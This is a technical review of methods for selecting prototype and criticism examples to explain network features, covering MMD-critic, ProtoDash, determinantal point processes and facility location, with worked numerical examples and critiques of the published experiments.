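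Jitkrittum (2017), in reading-group slides named after the paper, asks what would happen without the determinant. In the dog example, the first 49 criticisms would all be dogs in costume. With the determinant, no kind can appear twice, and the first four criticisms are a dog in costume, a dog outdoors, a dog indoors and the corrupted file. The outdoor and indoor dogs duplicate the prototypes, which the determinant does not prevent because it covers only the criticisms. The corrupted file is chosen because it is unlike the rest.

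Real photographs of the same kind are less alike than this, but the determinant can still outweigh the witness values. Two criticisms with a similarity of 0.5 incur a penalty of 0.29, almost six times the largest witness value in the table. The formula has no parameter for adjusting the balance between the two terms.

### Digits, dogs and aeroplanes

Kim and colleagues first tested their prototypes on scans of handwritten digits collected by the US Postal Service. They gave each test image the label of its nearest prototype and counted the errors. MMD-critic did about as well as two existing methods of choosing prototypes, or better, and its error fell especially fast over the first few prototypes. But the comparisons used up to 4,000 prototypes, while a feature display has perhaps ten.

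The researchers did not include the criticisms in this test but judged them by eye. They report that the prototypes show common ways of writing each digit and that the criticisms are clearly outliers. The determinant may largely explain why the criticisms are outliers, since the witness function gives isolated points low values.

In a second test, the researchers used photographs of two dog breeds, representing each photograph by 2,048 numbers from an image-recognition network. The criticisms for one breed included a black-and-white picture and dogs in motion, and those for the other included dogs in costumes, which the researchers call unusual but potentially frequent. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) reports a similar result for small photographs of aeroplanes. The criticisms were planes on a white background or with an unusual shape, and the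 survey concludes from this that most planes in the collection are passenger aircraft in the sky.

These criticisms are useful for understanding a photo collection, but they are less certain to help explain a feature, because they reflect whatever the embedding measures. A black-and-white photograph might activate a dog feature in the same way as a colour one, yet take up a place that could have gone to an example of a second sense. Comparing examples by what caused the activation would be one way to avoid this, as with the mud shared by the paws and the grille.

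### A pilot study with four participants

Kim and colleagues ran a small experiment with photographs from the same source to test whether criticisms help people. For each question, participants saw six groups of animals of one general type, such as red foxes and kit foxes, and had to say which group a new photograph belonged to. Guessing would be right about 17% of the time.

Participants saw the groups presented in four ways. One showed all the images, 100 per species. The other three showed prototypes only, prototypes with criticisms, or a random sample, with the same number of images in each. The four participants, all men, each answered 21 questions, the first three for practice. The order of presentation varied between participants to balance out any learning.

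| Presentation | Correct answers (standard deviation) | Minutes per question (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypes and criticisms | 87.5% (20%) | 1.37 (0.80) |
| Prototypes only | 75% (41%) | 1.04 (0.28) |
| Random sample | 55% (38%) | 1.31 (0.59) |
| All images | 56% (33%) | 1.86 (0.67) |

Participants were most accurate when they saw both prototypes and criticisms, but they were about a third slower than with prototypes alone. One participant said the criticisms made it easier to find the prototypes' defining characteristics. If that is how criticisms help, they might also help explain a network feature by showing which properties its typical examples share only by accident.

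The study is too small to establish any of this. Without the practice questions, there were 72 answers in total. If they were split evenly, each presentation got 18, so the gap between 87.5% and 75% is about two answers. If the standard deviations describe differences between the four participants, and the presentations are treated as independent, the standard error is roughly 23 points for this 12.5-point gap and about 21 points for the 32.5-point gap between prototypes with criticisms and the random sample. Each participant saw every presentation, so individual scores could give a more precise comparison.

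With prototypes alone, the four scores had a mean of 75% and a standard deviation of 41%. Since scores must lie between 0% and 100%, this is possible only if one of them was about 14% or less. The other three must then average at least 95%, which is better than the average with criticisms. The apparent benefit of criticisms could therefore come from one person doing badly. The number of participants is also uncertain, because Kim and colleagues give it as three in their slides.

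Even a reliable benefit from the criticisms would not have shown that the witness function was the reason for it. In the referees' reports published by the conference (NIPS, 2016), one referee suggested that participants might have done equally well with criticisms chosen at random. Another called the baselines "straw-men" and complained that the paper compared MMD-critic only with methods for choosing prototypes, not with methods for finding outliers.

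The pilot does show that people can do the task and that a larger study would be worthwhile. Kim and colleagues present it that way, and said they intended to run a larger study. Nine years later, *SAMOSA* (2025), a paper about choosing which images to have people label, still cited the pilot as evidence for the value of criticisms, which suggests that no larger study has become the standard reference. Other researchers have used MMD-critic without testing whether criticisms are valuable. For example, *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022) compares human and machine explanations, and uses MMD-critic only to find a typical image of each class.

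### Later tests with small selections

Bista, Mathews and colleagues (2018), in *Comparative Document Summarisation via Classification*, tested MMD-critic on example sets closer in size to a feature display. They chose 2, 4, 8 or 16 examples per digit from the same postal scans, trained classifiers on them and measured accuracy on new scans. Half of MMD-critic's examples were prototypes and half were criticisms. Most of the methods they compared performed well, but MMD-critic did poorly because it sometimes left out a digit.

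The comparison was uneven, since the other methods chose a fixed number of examples for each digit and MMD-critic chose from the unlabelled pool. However, the unlabelled setting is the realistic one for features, because nobody knows a feature's senses in advance and so no method can choose a fixed number of examples for each. The missing digits show that prototypes and criticisms together can still omit a whole kind of input, even a fairly common one.

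Bista and colleagues also tested greedy search in a study with online workers, who saw four example news articles from each of two months and decided which month another article came from. The study did not include MMD-critic, but it included a related MMD score that favours articles typical of one month and unlike those of the other. They optimized this score either by greedy search or by adjusting all the examples together and then moving each to the nearest real article. Workers were at least 7% more accurate with examples chosen the second way than with any of the alternatives. Bista and colleagues suggest that early greedy choices tend to cluster around the first one, which matters more with four examples than with hundreds.

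Different samples of the same data can also produce quite different summaries. Williamson and Henderson took two random sets of 250 school yearbook photographs from the 1990s and summarized each with a weighted method that also minimizes MMD. The summaries shared no photographs, and the researchers found it hard to tell by eye that they represented the same population. Someone comparing prototypes for two features, or for one feature on two text collections, could easily mistake such variation for a difference in meaning. Williamson and Henderson address this by choosing one set of examples for both collections and letting only the weights differ.

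## ProtoDash: prototypes with weights

MMD-critic counts every prototype equally, so it can show that one kind of example is more common than another only by choosing more prototypes of that kind. *Efficient Data Representation by Selecting Prototypes with Importance Weights* (Gurumoorthy, Dhurandhar and colleagues, 2017) removes this restriction with ProtoDash, which gives each prototype a weight indicating how much of the data it represents. One photograph of a dog outdoors can then stand for 570 such photographs. In a feature display, the weights could show the reader how common each kind of example is.

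### The objective

ProtoDash also minimizes MMD, but it compares the average vector of the data with a weighted sum of the prototypes' vectors. This is equivalent to choosing the weights w that maximize

l(w) = w·μ − ½ w·Kw

where no weight is negative and at most m weights are above zero. Each candidate has one entry in μ, its average similarity to the data. K is the table of similarities among the candidates. The first term rewards weight on typical examples, and the second penalizes weight on examples that resemble one another.

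MMD² equals the average similarity within the data minus 2l(w). If each of the m weights is 1/m, then 2l(w) is J, the score that MMD-critic maximizes. Gurumoorthy and colleagues rule out negative weights because a prototype that counted against the data it represents would confuse readers.

### Choosing an example and refitting the weights

The gradient of l is μ − Kw. A candidate's entry in the gradient is the rate at which l rises as its weight increases. In each round, ProtoDash adds the candidate with the largest entry, refits the weights of the examples chosen so far, and recomputes the gradient. The table shows three rounds for the four sentences about whiskers, paws, a grille and a doorknob.

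| Round | Whiskers | Paws | Grille | Doorknob | Weights after refitting | MMD² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | **0.54** | 0.34 | 0.25 | Paws 0.54 | 0.103 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.15 | **0.25** | Paws 0.54, doorknob 0.25 | 0.041 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0 | **0.15** | 0 | Paws 0.48, doorknob 0.25, grille 0.17 | 0.017 |

All weights start at zero, so the first gradient equals μ, and ProtoDash picks the paws sentence first because it is the most typical. The paws sentence's weight of 0.54 accounts for most of what the whiskers sentence would contribute, so the gradient entry for the whiskers sentence falls from 0.45 to 0.02.

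Refitting means finding the weights at which the gradient is zero for every chosen example. In the third round, the weights of the paws and the grille must satisfy

paws + 0.36 × grille = 0.54

0.36 × paws + grille = 0.34

which gives 0.48 and 0.17. The doorknob has no similarity to either, so its weight stays at 0.25. If a solution contained a negative weight, ProtoDash would have to solve a constrained version of the problem instead.

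MMD-critic chose the same three sentences, but with equal weights their MMD² is 0.055, more than three times as high as with ProtoDash's weights. ProtoDash's weights add up to 0.90 here because the method doesn't require them to sum to 1. A display could show each weight as a percentage of the total.

ProtoDash can stop before it reaches m examples if no remaining candidate has a positive gradient, because then no further example can improve the match. A researcher can also set a minimum improvement, so that a simple feature might get three examples and a complicated one fifteen.

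### Weights and small groups

MMD-critic tends to leave out small groups. In the collection of 1,000 dog photographs, where 4.9% of the dogs wear costumes, it doesn't choose a costumed dog until its ninth prototype. If the kernel treats photographs of the same kind as identical, ProtoDash chooses a costumed dog as its third prototype, because its first two fully account for the outdoor and indoor dogs and another of either kind would add nothing.

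Real photographs of the same kind differ from one another, and this can reverse the comparison. Suppose two different photographs of the same kind have similarity s, while photographs of different kinds still have similarity 0.

| Similarity s within a kind | First costumed dog, ProtoDash | First costumed dog, MMD-critic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3rd | 9th |
| 0.9 | 4th | 9th |
| 0.8 | 6th | 9th |
| 0.7 | 9th | 9th |
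| 0.5 | 19th | 9th |

Each outdoor dog that MMD-critic adds raises the share of outdoor dogs among the prototypes, until that share is too high. ProtoDash can add an outdoor dog and lower the weights of the others to compensate. The extra photograph still improves the match, because averaging several outdoor dogs cancels out what is peculiar to each. With s = 0.5, ProtoDash chooses eleven outdoor dogs and seven indoor dogs before the first dog in costume.

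Weights therefore help a rare sense of a feature appear only if examples of its most common sense are fairly similar to one another under the kernel. Gurumoorthy and colleagues used a Gaussian kernel and chose its width by cross-validation, trying several widths and keeping the one that performed best on held-out data. That requires a task with measurable performance, such as classifying digits. It is less clear how to choose the width for a feature whose senses nobody has labelled.

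### ProtoGreedy and weak submodularity

Gurumoorthy and colleagues also describe a slower method, ProtoGreedy. It tries adding each candidate in turn, refits the weights every time, and keeps the candidate that raises l the most, whereas ProtoDash uses the gradient to choose the next example. To choose ten examples from the 7,650 active tokens of the Llama-3.3-70B feature, ProtoGreedy would solve 76,455 small optimization problems, while ProtoDash would solve ten.

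The shortcut works because the gradient gives a lower bound on the improvement. If every example has similarity 1 to itself, adding a candidate with gradient g raises l by at least g²/2, even before refitting the other weights. For the grille in round three, this bound is 0.0106 and the actual improvement is 0.0122. ProtoGreedy would choose the same three sentences. In the researchers' experiments, the two methods performed almost identically, but ProtoDash was over three times faster on retail data and had a far larger speed advantage on handwritten digits.

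The same choice arises in statistics when someone selects a few variables for a model. Elenberg, Khanna and colleagues (2016), in *Restricted Strong Convexity Implies Weak Submodularity*, analyse one method that follows the gradient and another that refits the model for every candidate variable. They prove guarantees for both using a weaker form of submodularity. Gurumoorthy and colleagues had to prove new versions of these results because their weights cannot be negative.

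A submodular score has diminishing returns. A ratio measures how far a score falls short of this. It is the sum of the gains from adding each of several new items alone to a chosen set, divided by the gain from adding them all together. For a submodular score, the ratio is never below 1. A score is weakly submodular if the ratio can fall below 1 but always stays above some positive number γ.

The four sentences show how the ratio can fall below 1. If we have already chosen the paws, adding the whiskers alone lowers MMD² by 0.001 and adding the grille alone lowers it by 0.024, for a total of 0.025. Adding both lowers it by 0.041, because much of the weight that the paws had for cats and for mud can then shift to the whiskers and the grille. The ratio is about 0.62.

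ProtoGreedy achieves at least 1 − e^(−γ) of the best possible score if the score is weakly submodular, is zero for an empty set, and never falls as examples are added. ProtoDash's score meets the last two conditions. It is zero for an empty set, and adding an example never lowers it, because the new example can take a weight of zero, whereas adding an example can lower MMD-critic's J.

ProtoDash has its own guarantee of 1 − e^(−c/C). If the kernel gives every example a similarity of 1 to itself, C is 1, and c is at least the smallest eigenvalue of the similarity table for any 2m candidates. This eigenvalue is 1 if the candidates are unrelated and approaches 0 as one of them becomes a near-copy of another or a blend of several.

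MMD-critic's guarantee requires the similarities between different points to be close to zero. ProtoDash's guarantee holds for any positive definite kernel, including a Gaussian kernel of any width, as long as there are no exact duplicates. This answers a question that Kim and colleagues had left open, but the guaranteed percentage can be very low. It is 39% if all candidates have similarity 0.5 to each other, and about 1% if just two of them have similarity 0.99. Such near-copies are common in large text collections.

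Actual results can be much better than the guarantee. For the four sentences, the smallest eigenvalue is 0.12, which guarantees at least 12% of the best score, but the three sentences ProtoDash chose achieve 99% of it. The theorem is mainly useful as a reason to remove near-copies before choosing examples, and as evidence that ordinary data won't violate some hidden requirement of the method.

### Representing one collection with examples from another

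ProtoDash can choose prototypes from one dataset to represent another. Gurumoorthy and colleagues distinguish the target set, which the prototypes should represent, from the source set, which supplies them. Each entry of μ is then a source example's average similarity to the examples in the target set, while K contains only the similarities between source examples.

They tested this on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The source was always a random sample of 1,500 images with roughly equal numbers of each digit. The target contained 5,420 images, at first with equal shares of all ten digits. The researchers then raised one digit's share to 30%, 50%, 70%, 90% and 100%, and divided the remainder equally among the other nine. They did this for every digit and repeated the experiment with 100 random samples. Each method chose 200 prototypes, and the researchers classified every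 target image by the label of its nearest prototype.

K-medoids, a clustering method that represents each cluster by one of its members, was slightly better than ProtoDash when the target was balanced. As the target became more skewed, ProtoDash's accuracy rose sharply while its closest competitors' did not. When the target contained only one digit, ProtoDash chose that digit almost exclusively and gave it all the weight. This presumably describes only the prototypes with a meaningful weight, because the source had about 150 images of each digit, too few to fill a set of 200 prototypes.

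Much of ProtoDash's advantage came from an uneven comparison, because K-medoids and MMD-critic chose the same prototypes whatever the target was. An earlier version of the paper, *ProtoDash* (Gurumoorthy, Dhurandhar and Cecchi, 2017), includes a fairer test in which MMD-critic also chose source examples to match the target. MMD-critic improved but still did worse than ProtoDash. When the target contained only one digit, ProtoDash was 10% more likely than the adapted MMD-critic to choose that digit if it first selected two or three times as many prototypes as it needed and then kept those with the highest weights.

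The retail experiment used about 80 million customers of an online shop, including about 2 million members of its loyalty programme. ProtoDash chose 1.5 million regular customers to represent the loyalty members, and the researchers trained a model on both groups to predict spending. ProtoGreedy gave a slightly lower error than ProtoDash, but ProtoDash's error was well below those of the other selection methods and of a model trained on all the data, and less than half that of the adapted MMD-critic. Of the 100 regular customers with the highest weights, 83 joined the loyalty programme the following year. The researchers give no such figure for the other methods, so it is hard to tell how much of this is due to ProtoDash. The selection of 1.5 million customers is also too large for anyone to read as a summary.

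In the third experiment, on 40 American health questionnaires, ten prototypes were enough for each questionnaire, which is closer to the size of a feature display. Adding more improved the objective little. The researchers ranked the questionnaires by how well each one's prototypes represented the others, and their top ten agreed with a public health expert's list more than those of competing methods did. They also found that the early childhood questionnaire best represented the one on income, and took this as evidence that childhood affects income. But a match between one questionnaire's prototypes and another's answers is not evidence of cause.

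A later comparison is less favourable to ProtoDash. *SPOT* (Gurumoorthy, Jawanpuria and Mishra, 2021) compared ProtoDash, MMD-critic and a new method on photographs of ten kinds of object from four sources, including Amazon product pictures and webcam images. Each method chose prototypes from one source to represent another, for all twelve pairings. Average accuracy was 72.1% for ProtoDash, 73.0% for MMD-critic and 86.3% for the new method, which matches each target image to its most similar prototype. The new method also adjusted the prototypes to resemble the target. With a similar adjustment, ProtoDash reached 75.2% and MMD-critic 77.4%.

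ProtoDash beat MMD-critic in only five of the twelve pairings. The comparison used a nearest-prototype classifier, which ignores the weights once the examples are chosen. The results are evidence that weighting doesn't reliably lead to better examples, but they cannot show whether readers would benefit from seeing the weights.

### Choosing a target for a feature

For a network feature, the target can be all of its activating examples and the source a smaller set that is easy to read. This saves computation for features that are active very often. For the Gemma feature with 1.1 million active tokens and 5,000 short, clean passages as candidates, μ requires about 5.5 billion similarities instead of more than a trillion, and ProtoDash needs only the columns of K for the chosen examples. Rare kinds of input still contribute to μ, but ProtoDash can show one only if the 5,000 candidates include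 an example of it.

The candidates should activate the feature, because an inactive passage may be close to the active ones in the embedding. The researcher should also report the remaining MMD², since ProtoDash returns the best available examples even when none is good. If someone used Wikipedia sentences to represent the song questions that activate BERT's neuron 221, a large remaining MMD² would indicate that Wikipedia has no close equivalent.

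The target examples can also have weights of their own. Nothing in the derivation requires them to count equally, so a researcher could weight each activating example xᵢ by its activation aᵢ:

μⱼ = Σ aᵢ k(xᵢ, zⱼ) / Σ aᵢ

Here zⱼ is a candidate. The prototypes would then represent where the feature contributes most to an SAE's reconstruction, rather than everywhere it is active. But this favours strong senses over weak ones. For the neuron with 950 cat pictures, 45 cars and 5 oddities, if cars activate it half as strongly as cats do, weighting by activation reduces the cars' share of the target from 4.5% to about 2.3%. Raising the activations to a higher power would shift the target further towards the top examples. An unweighted target is safer for someone looking for a weak second sense.

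The choice of embedding matters as much for ProtoDash as for MMD-critic. Xplique, software from the DEEL research project, includes ProtoDash, ProtoGreedy and MMD-critic, and lets users compare examples through a projection based on the model they want to explain. This could reduce the influence of irrelevant similarities, such as the mud on both the paws and the grille.

### Do low weights identify criticisms?

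Gurumoorthy and colleagues say that ProtoDash finds criticisms as well as prototypes, and describe criticisms as the "farthest (or least weighted)" examples. Distance and low weight are different properties, and only distance is closely related to whether an example is a criticism.

Low weights do sometimes identify unusual examples. If the kernel cannot distinguish between dog photographs of the same kind, four prototypes have weights of 0.57, 0.38, 0.049 and 0.001. The lowest two belong to the costumed dog and the corrupted file.

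For the four sentences, by contrast, the grille has the lowest weight after three rounds, 0.17, although the doorknob is the outlier. Some of the grille's weight shifts to the paws because both involve mud. The doorknob's weight isn't reduced, since it has nothing in common with the others. If ProtoDash also adds the whiskers, all four weights become 0.25 and no longer distinguish the sentences.

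Near-copies can even lead ProtoDash to give the lowest weights to the most common kind of example. Suppose that 60% of a feature's activating passages are variations on one sentence, with similarity 0.98 to each other, and the other 40% are exact copies of an unrelated licence notice. ProtoDash first chooses one of each. A second copy of the notice would add nothing, so the third example is another variation. The two variations then split their weight and get 0.30 each, while the notice gets 0.40. A reader who assumed that low weights marked exceptions would conclude that most of the passages were exceptions.

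Printing μ beside the weight would help to tell these cases apart, because μ minus the weight is the part of an example's typicality that the other prototypes already account for. For the doorknob, μ and the weight are both 0.25, so it has no overlap with the others. For the grille, μ is 0.34 and the weight is 0.17, so half of its typicality comes from its resemblance to the paws.

A more basic problem is that low-weighted prototypes don't meet MMD-critic's standard for criticisms, which are points where the witness function is far from zero. For weighted prototypes, the witness function is the gradient μ − Kw, which is each point's average similarity to the data minus its weighted similarity to the prototypes. Refitting the weights makes this zero at every prototype with a positive weight, including the lowest-weighted one.

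The better candidates for criticisms are the examples that ProtoDash has not chosen but whose gradient is still high. ProtoDash always adds the example with the largest positive witness value next. When the paws sentence is the only prototype, that example is the doorknob sentence. MMD-critic chose the whiskers sentence instead because it gives the paws sentence a full weight of 1. ProtoDash avoids this problem by fitting a weight of 0.54.

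In the MNIST experiment, Gurumoorthy and colleagues showed the digits farthest from the prototypes and judged by eye that their zeros were more malformed than MMD-critic's, and therefore better criticisms. The SPOT experiments also found criticisms with a witness function rather than by looking for low weights.

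## Determinantal point processes and coverage: choosing examples that differ

MMD-critic and ProtoDash choose prototypes that match the distribution of the data, so the prototypes differ from one another only as much as that requires. A determinantal point process (DPP), which makes variety the main aim, is a probability distribution over subsets of a collection in which including one item makes similar items less likely. DPPs were first used in quantum physics to describe particles that repel one another. *Determinantal Point Processes for Machine Learning* (Kulesza and Taskar, 2012) describes their use for choosing search results, sentences for a summary and news stories for a timeline.

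For search results, a DPP favours a set that covers several aspects of a query over one that covers only the most popular aspect. A top-k display of a polysemantic feature can show only one of the feature's meanings, just as a page of results can cover only one meaning of an ambiguous word.

### The determinant as a squared volume

A DPP gives a subset S the probability

P(S) = det(L_S) / det(L + I)

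L is a table of similarities for the whole collection, L_S contains only the rows and columns of L for the members of S, and I is the identity matrix. The denominator equals the sum of det(L_S) over all subsets, counting the empty set's determinant as 1, so the probabilities add up to 1.

If each example is a vector and L contains their inner products, det(L_S) is the squared volume of the box whose edges are the vectors in S. For two vectors of length 1, the box is a parallelogram whose area is 1 when they are at right angles and falls to 0 as they approach the same direction. With similarity s, the squared area is 1 − s². The table shows the result for a collection of two examples.

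| Similarity | Squared area | Chance of neither | Chance of only the first | Chance of only the second | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 30% | 30% | 30% | 11% |
| 1 | 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0% |

Unrelated examples behave like two independent coin tosses, and identical ones never appear together.

The determinant also accounts for overlap with several examples at once. If a display already contains the sentence about the cat's whiskers and another purely about mud, the sentence about muddy paws adds no volume, because its vector is a combination of the other two. A rule that compares examples only in pairs might still add it, since its similarity is 0.8 to the first and 0.6 to the second.

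### Quality and similarity

When every vector has length 1, each example on its own has a determinant of 1, so a corrupted file scores as high as a clear, typical picture. In larger sets, a DPP is more likely to include the corrupted file because it resembles nothing else. If a DPP chooses two of the four sentences about whiskers, paws, a grille and a doorknob, it includes the doorknob sentence 57% of the time, more often than any other.

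The remedy is to give each example a quality q and split the table into two parts:

L_ij = q_i q_j S_ij

Here S_ij is the similarity between examples i and j, and q_i is the length of example i's vector. Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Efficient Biomedical In-Context Learning*, write out the effect on a subset:

log det(L_S) = Σ log(q_i²) + log det(S_S)

The first term depends only on quality and the second only on similarity. Doubling an example's quality quadruples the determinant of every set that contains it, which is enough to offset a similarity of up to 0.87 to an example already in the set.

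A researcher can measure quality by typicality, an example's average similarity to the data. The doorknob's chance of appearing in a pair then falls from 57% to 34%, and the most probable pair is the paws and the grille. A researcher could also use activation as quality, but this brings back some of top-k's bias toward strong senses.

### Drawing a random set of fixed size

A DPP doesn't fix the number of examples. For the four sentences with equal quality, it chooses none of them 8% of the time, one 31%, two 40%, three 19% and all four 2%. Doubling every quality raises the average number chosen from 1.8 to 2.8, even though the sentences' relative quality is unchanged.

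Kulesza and Taskar (2011), in *k-DPPs*, object that this mixes up two decisions, how many items to show and which ones. They fix the size at k and compare only sets of that size:

P(S) = det(L_S) / (sum of det(L_S′) over all sets S′ of size k)

Doubling every quality now multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same amount, so the probability stays the same. A feature display with room for ten examples would use k = 10.

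Adding up the determinants of every possible set of ten would take far too long, but the paper gives an exact method that avoids this. The method first breaks L into eigenvectors, which are independent directions in the data, each with an eigenvalue that grows with the number of examples lying along it. It then picks k of these directions at random, favouring those with large eigenvalues. Finally, it draws one example at a time, with a probability that depends on how much of the example's vector lies in the remaining directions. After each draw, it removes that example's contribution from those directions.

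The 1,000 dog photographs show how a determinantal point process treats small groups. If the kernel treats photographs of the same kind as identical, its matrix has four nonzero eigenvalues, equal to the sizes of the four groups. A draw of three photographs then contains one dog outdoors, one indoors and one of the 49 in costume 97.6% of the time. MMD-critic doesn't include a costumed dog until it selects nine photographs. A draw of five is impossible here, because any five photographs include two of the same kind. Real photographs differ enough to make larger draws possible, but near-copies still almost never appear together.

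Once the eigenvectors are known, drawing k of N examples takes on the order of N × k² steps, or about 765,000 to draw ten of the 7,650 active tokens of the Llama-3.3-70B feature. Finding the eigenvectors takes much longer, but Kulesza and Taskar describe a dual representation that helps with large collections. If each embedding has 768 numbers and the kernel is the plain inner product, a 768 by 768 table is enough to find the eigenvectors.

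Each draw gives a different display. This is inconvenient for a reference page about a feature, but a reader could request several draws and check whether they lead to the same explanation.

### The most probable set

A fixed display needs a single set of examples, and the natural choice is the set with the largest determinant. However, that set can be unrepresentative of random draws.

Suppose a neuron has 100 activating pictures: 60 cats, 38 cars, one doorknob and one blank page. For simplicity, all have equal quality, and two pictures of the same kind have similarity 1. A cat and a car have similarity 0.3. The doorknob and the blank page each have similarity 0.1 to any cat or car, and 0 to each other. The display has room for two pictures.

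| Pair | Determinant | Number of such pairs | Chance in a random draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cat and a car | 0.91 | 2,280 | 91.4% |
| A cat and an oddity | 0.99 | 120 | 5.2% |
| A car and an oddity | 0.99 | 76 | 3.3% |
| The doorknob and the blank page | 1 | 1 | 0.04% |

The most probable set is the doorknob and the blank page, which would come up about once in 2,270 random draws. Each cat-and-car pair is slightly less probable, but there are 2,280 of them. A random draw therefore reflects how common each kind of picture is, but the search for the largest determinant does not.

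Finding the largest determinant exactly is impractical for large collections, so researchers usually search greedily. Each step adds the example with the longest leftover, the part of its vector that the examples already chosen can't reproduce. When all qualities are equal, the first choice is arbitrary. Here, whichever example greedy search starts with, it adds an oddity next, so it never shows a cat and a car together. Using typicality as quality would correct this, because the cats have a typicality of 0.72, the cars 0.56 and the oddities 0.11.

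Kulesza and Taskar tested a choice much like the greedy step against human judgement. They showed online workers five images at a time from searches for cars, cities and dogs, and asked which of two further images was less similar to the five. As a check, some questions offered an exact copy of one of the five, and workers correctly rejected it 81% of the time. Five workers answered each of the other questions, and the researchers kept only the half or so on which at least four agreed. Random choices would have produced that much agreement 37.5% of the time, so people have only a modest shared sense of which image adds more variety.

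On the remaining questions, k-DPPs agreed with the workers significantly more often than maximal marginal relevance did. That older method adds one item at a time, weighing its relevance against its similarity to the items already chosen. The researchers built 55 similarity measures from colour, texture and layout, and fitted a combination of k-DPPs to workers' answers. Nobody has comparable judgements about a feature's activating examples, so a researcher who applies a DPP to those examples has to choose the similarity measure without human judgements as a guide.

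### Facility location

Someone trying to understand a neuron usually wants every common kind of input to have a representative, which is a different aim from making the representatives unlike each other. Facility location scores a set by this first aim:

F(S) = Σ_i max_{j in S} sim(i, j)

The formula takes each example i in the collection, measures its similarity to the most similar member of S, and adds up the results. The name comes from the problem of placing a few warehouses so that every customer has one nearby. K-medoids clustering has the same aim, and so does the matching method that beat ProtoDash and MMD-critic on photographs of objects.

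For the 100 pictures, facility location ranks the pairs in the opposite order from the determinant. A cat and a car score 98.2, a cat and an oddity 72.5, a car and an oddity 57.1, and the two oddities 11.8. The oddities score low because each is close only to itself.

In greedy selection, a new example's gain is the number of pictures it represents better than before, times the average improvement. For the neuron with 700 cat faces, 250 cat legs, 45 cars and 5 oddities, if faces and legs have similarity 0.8 and everything else is unrelated, the first example chosen is a face. Adding legs then improves 250 pictures by 0.2 each, a gain of 50, while adding a car improves 45 pictures by 1 each, a gain of 45. The display therefore shows a second facet of cats before it shows the second sense, cars. If the faces varied enough, several more could also come before the first car.

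A large group therefore gets more places when its members vary, while choosing an outlier adds at most 1 to the score if similarities are between 0 and 1. Facility location is safer than the determinant for a collection with many corrupted or irrelevant examples, but it is less likely to find a sense with only a few examples. It also gives the number of pictures for which each chosen example is the closest match, which is useful to print beside the display.

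Facility location, unlike MMD-critic's J, meets the conditions of the 1978 theorem whenever no similarity is negative. Greedy search then achieves at least 63% of the best possible score.

### Combining variety and coverage

Wang and colleagues add the two scores together:

f(S) = F(S) + λ log det(S_S)

They used this to choose worked examples for a language model's prompt in three tasks with biomedical text, such as finding interactions between drugs. They then used a second version of the same score to pick the most useful of these examples for the test questions. Compared with random selection and a method that used only coverage, their approach raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by 5% in the best case. Three to five examples in the prompt worked best. This is evidence that variety adds something to coverage when the examples are for a language model.

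The researchers also claim the 63% guarantee for the combined score if λ is small. With vectors of length 1, adding an example never raises the log-determinant, so the gain in coverage has to outweigh λ times the fall in the log-determinant. For a near-copy with similarity 0.99 to an example already chosen, the log-determinant falls by about 3.9, while coverage may rise by only 0.01. λ would then have to be below about 0.0026 for the guarantee to apply.

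A λ this small has almost no effect on the selection. In the example with 100 pictures, λ would have to exceed 300 before a cat and an oddity had a higher combined score than a cat and a car, because coverage is summed over the whole collection and the log-determinant isn't. A researcher who wants to balance coverage with the log-determinant would have to raise λ as the collection grows and give up the guarantee.

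### Selecting influential training examples

Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models*, tested facility location on displays of up to 25 examples. They explained individual outputs of language models, not features, by looking for a few training documents that supported each output. Their work is relevant to features because the usual way to explain an output is to rank training documents by estimated influence and show the top k, just as feature displays rank inputs by activation.

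They give two reasons from earlier research to distrust such a ranking. Its top documents are often outliers that seem influential for many different outputs, and these documents often repeat one another. In one example, several of the five top-ranked documents had almost the same prompt.

Their alternative considers only the 100 documents with the highest influence and adds them one at a time, choosing the one with the largest value of

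(gain in coverage + 1)^λ / cost^(1 − λ)

The cost is lower for more influential documents. With λ = 0, the method is ordinary top-k selection, and with λ = 1, the choice depends only on coverage within the 100 documents. In the case above, two of the redundant documents remained with λ = 0.25, one with 0.5 or 0.75, and none with 1. The researchers preferred coverage to scores that directly reward variety because such scores can favour outliers, as the determinant did with the doorknob and the blank page.

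To measure how relevant a selection was, they used gradients. An example's gradient is a list of numbers, one per weight of the model, showing how changing each weight would affect the model's error on that example. Let g be the gradient for the output and g₁ … g_k those of the selected documents. The researchers approximate g by a weighted sum Σ tᵢgᵢ, in which the weights are not negative and add up to 1. The score is

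10 log₁₀ (average ‖g‖² / average ‖g − Σ tᵢgᵢ‖²)

in decibels. A score of 10 means the squared error is a tenth of what an approximation of zero would give, a score of 0 means it is no better than zero, and a negative score means it is worse.

The researchers fine-tuned three small models, with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters, on instructions and answers. They then searched 86,600 training examples for documents to explain 1,000 test cases. Two methods, DataInf and LESS, estimated influence from gradients. A third, BM25, ranked documents by the words they shared with the test case. The comparison also included two earlier selection rules, AIDE and DIVINE, that reward influence and variety. The table gives average scores for ten documents.

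| Selection rule | DataInf | LESS | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most influential (top-k) | −22.9 | −22.3 | 22.2 |
| AIDE | −20.7 | −20.4 | 22.1 |
| DIVINE | −17.3 | −19.6 | 23.8 |
| Facility location, λ = 0.5 | −20.3 | −20.2 | 30.0 |
| Facility location, λ = 1 | −19.5 | −19.3 | 15.5 |
| Random | −2.6 | −2.6 | −2.6 |
| Least influential | −0.1 | −0.1 | −1.0 |

For BM25, "most influential" means the greatest overlap in words.

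With both gradient methods, plain top-k did worst. Facility location with λ = 0.5 reduced top-k's squared error by about 40%, but random documents had roughly a hundredth of top-k's error. With BM25, top-k was already good, and facility location with λ = 0.5 cut its error to about a sixth. Coverage alone did much worse than plain BM25. Coverage therefore helped most when the ranking was good and still influenced the selection, much as a DPP needs a sensible measure of quality.

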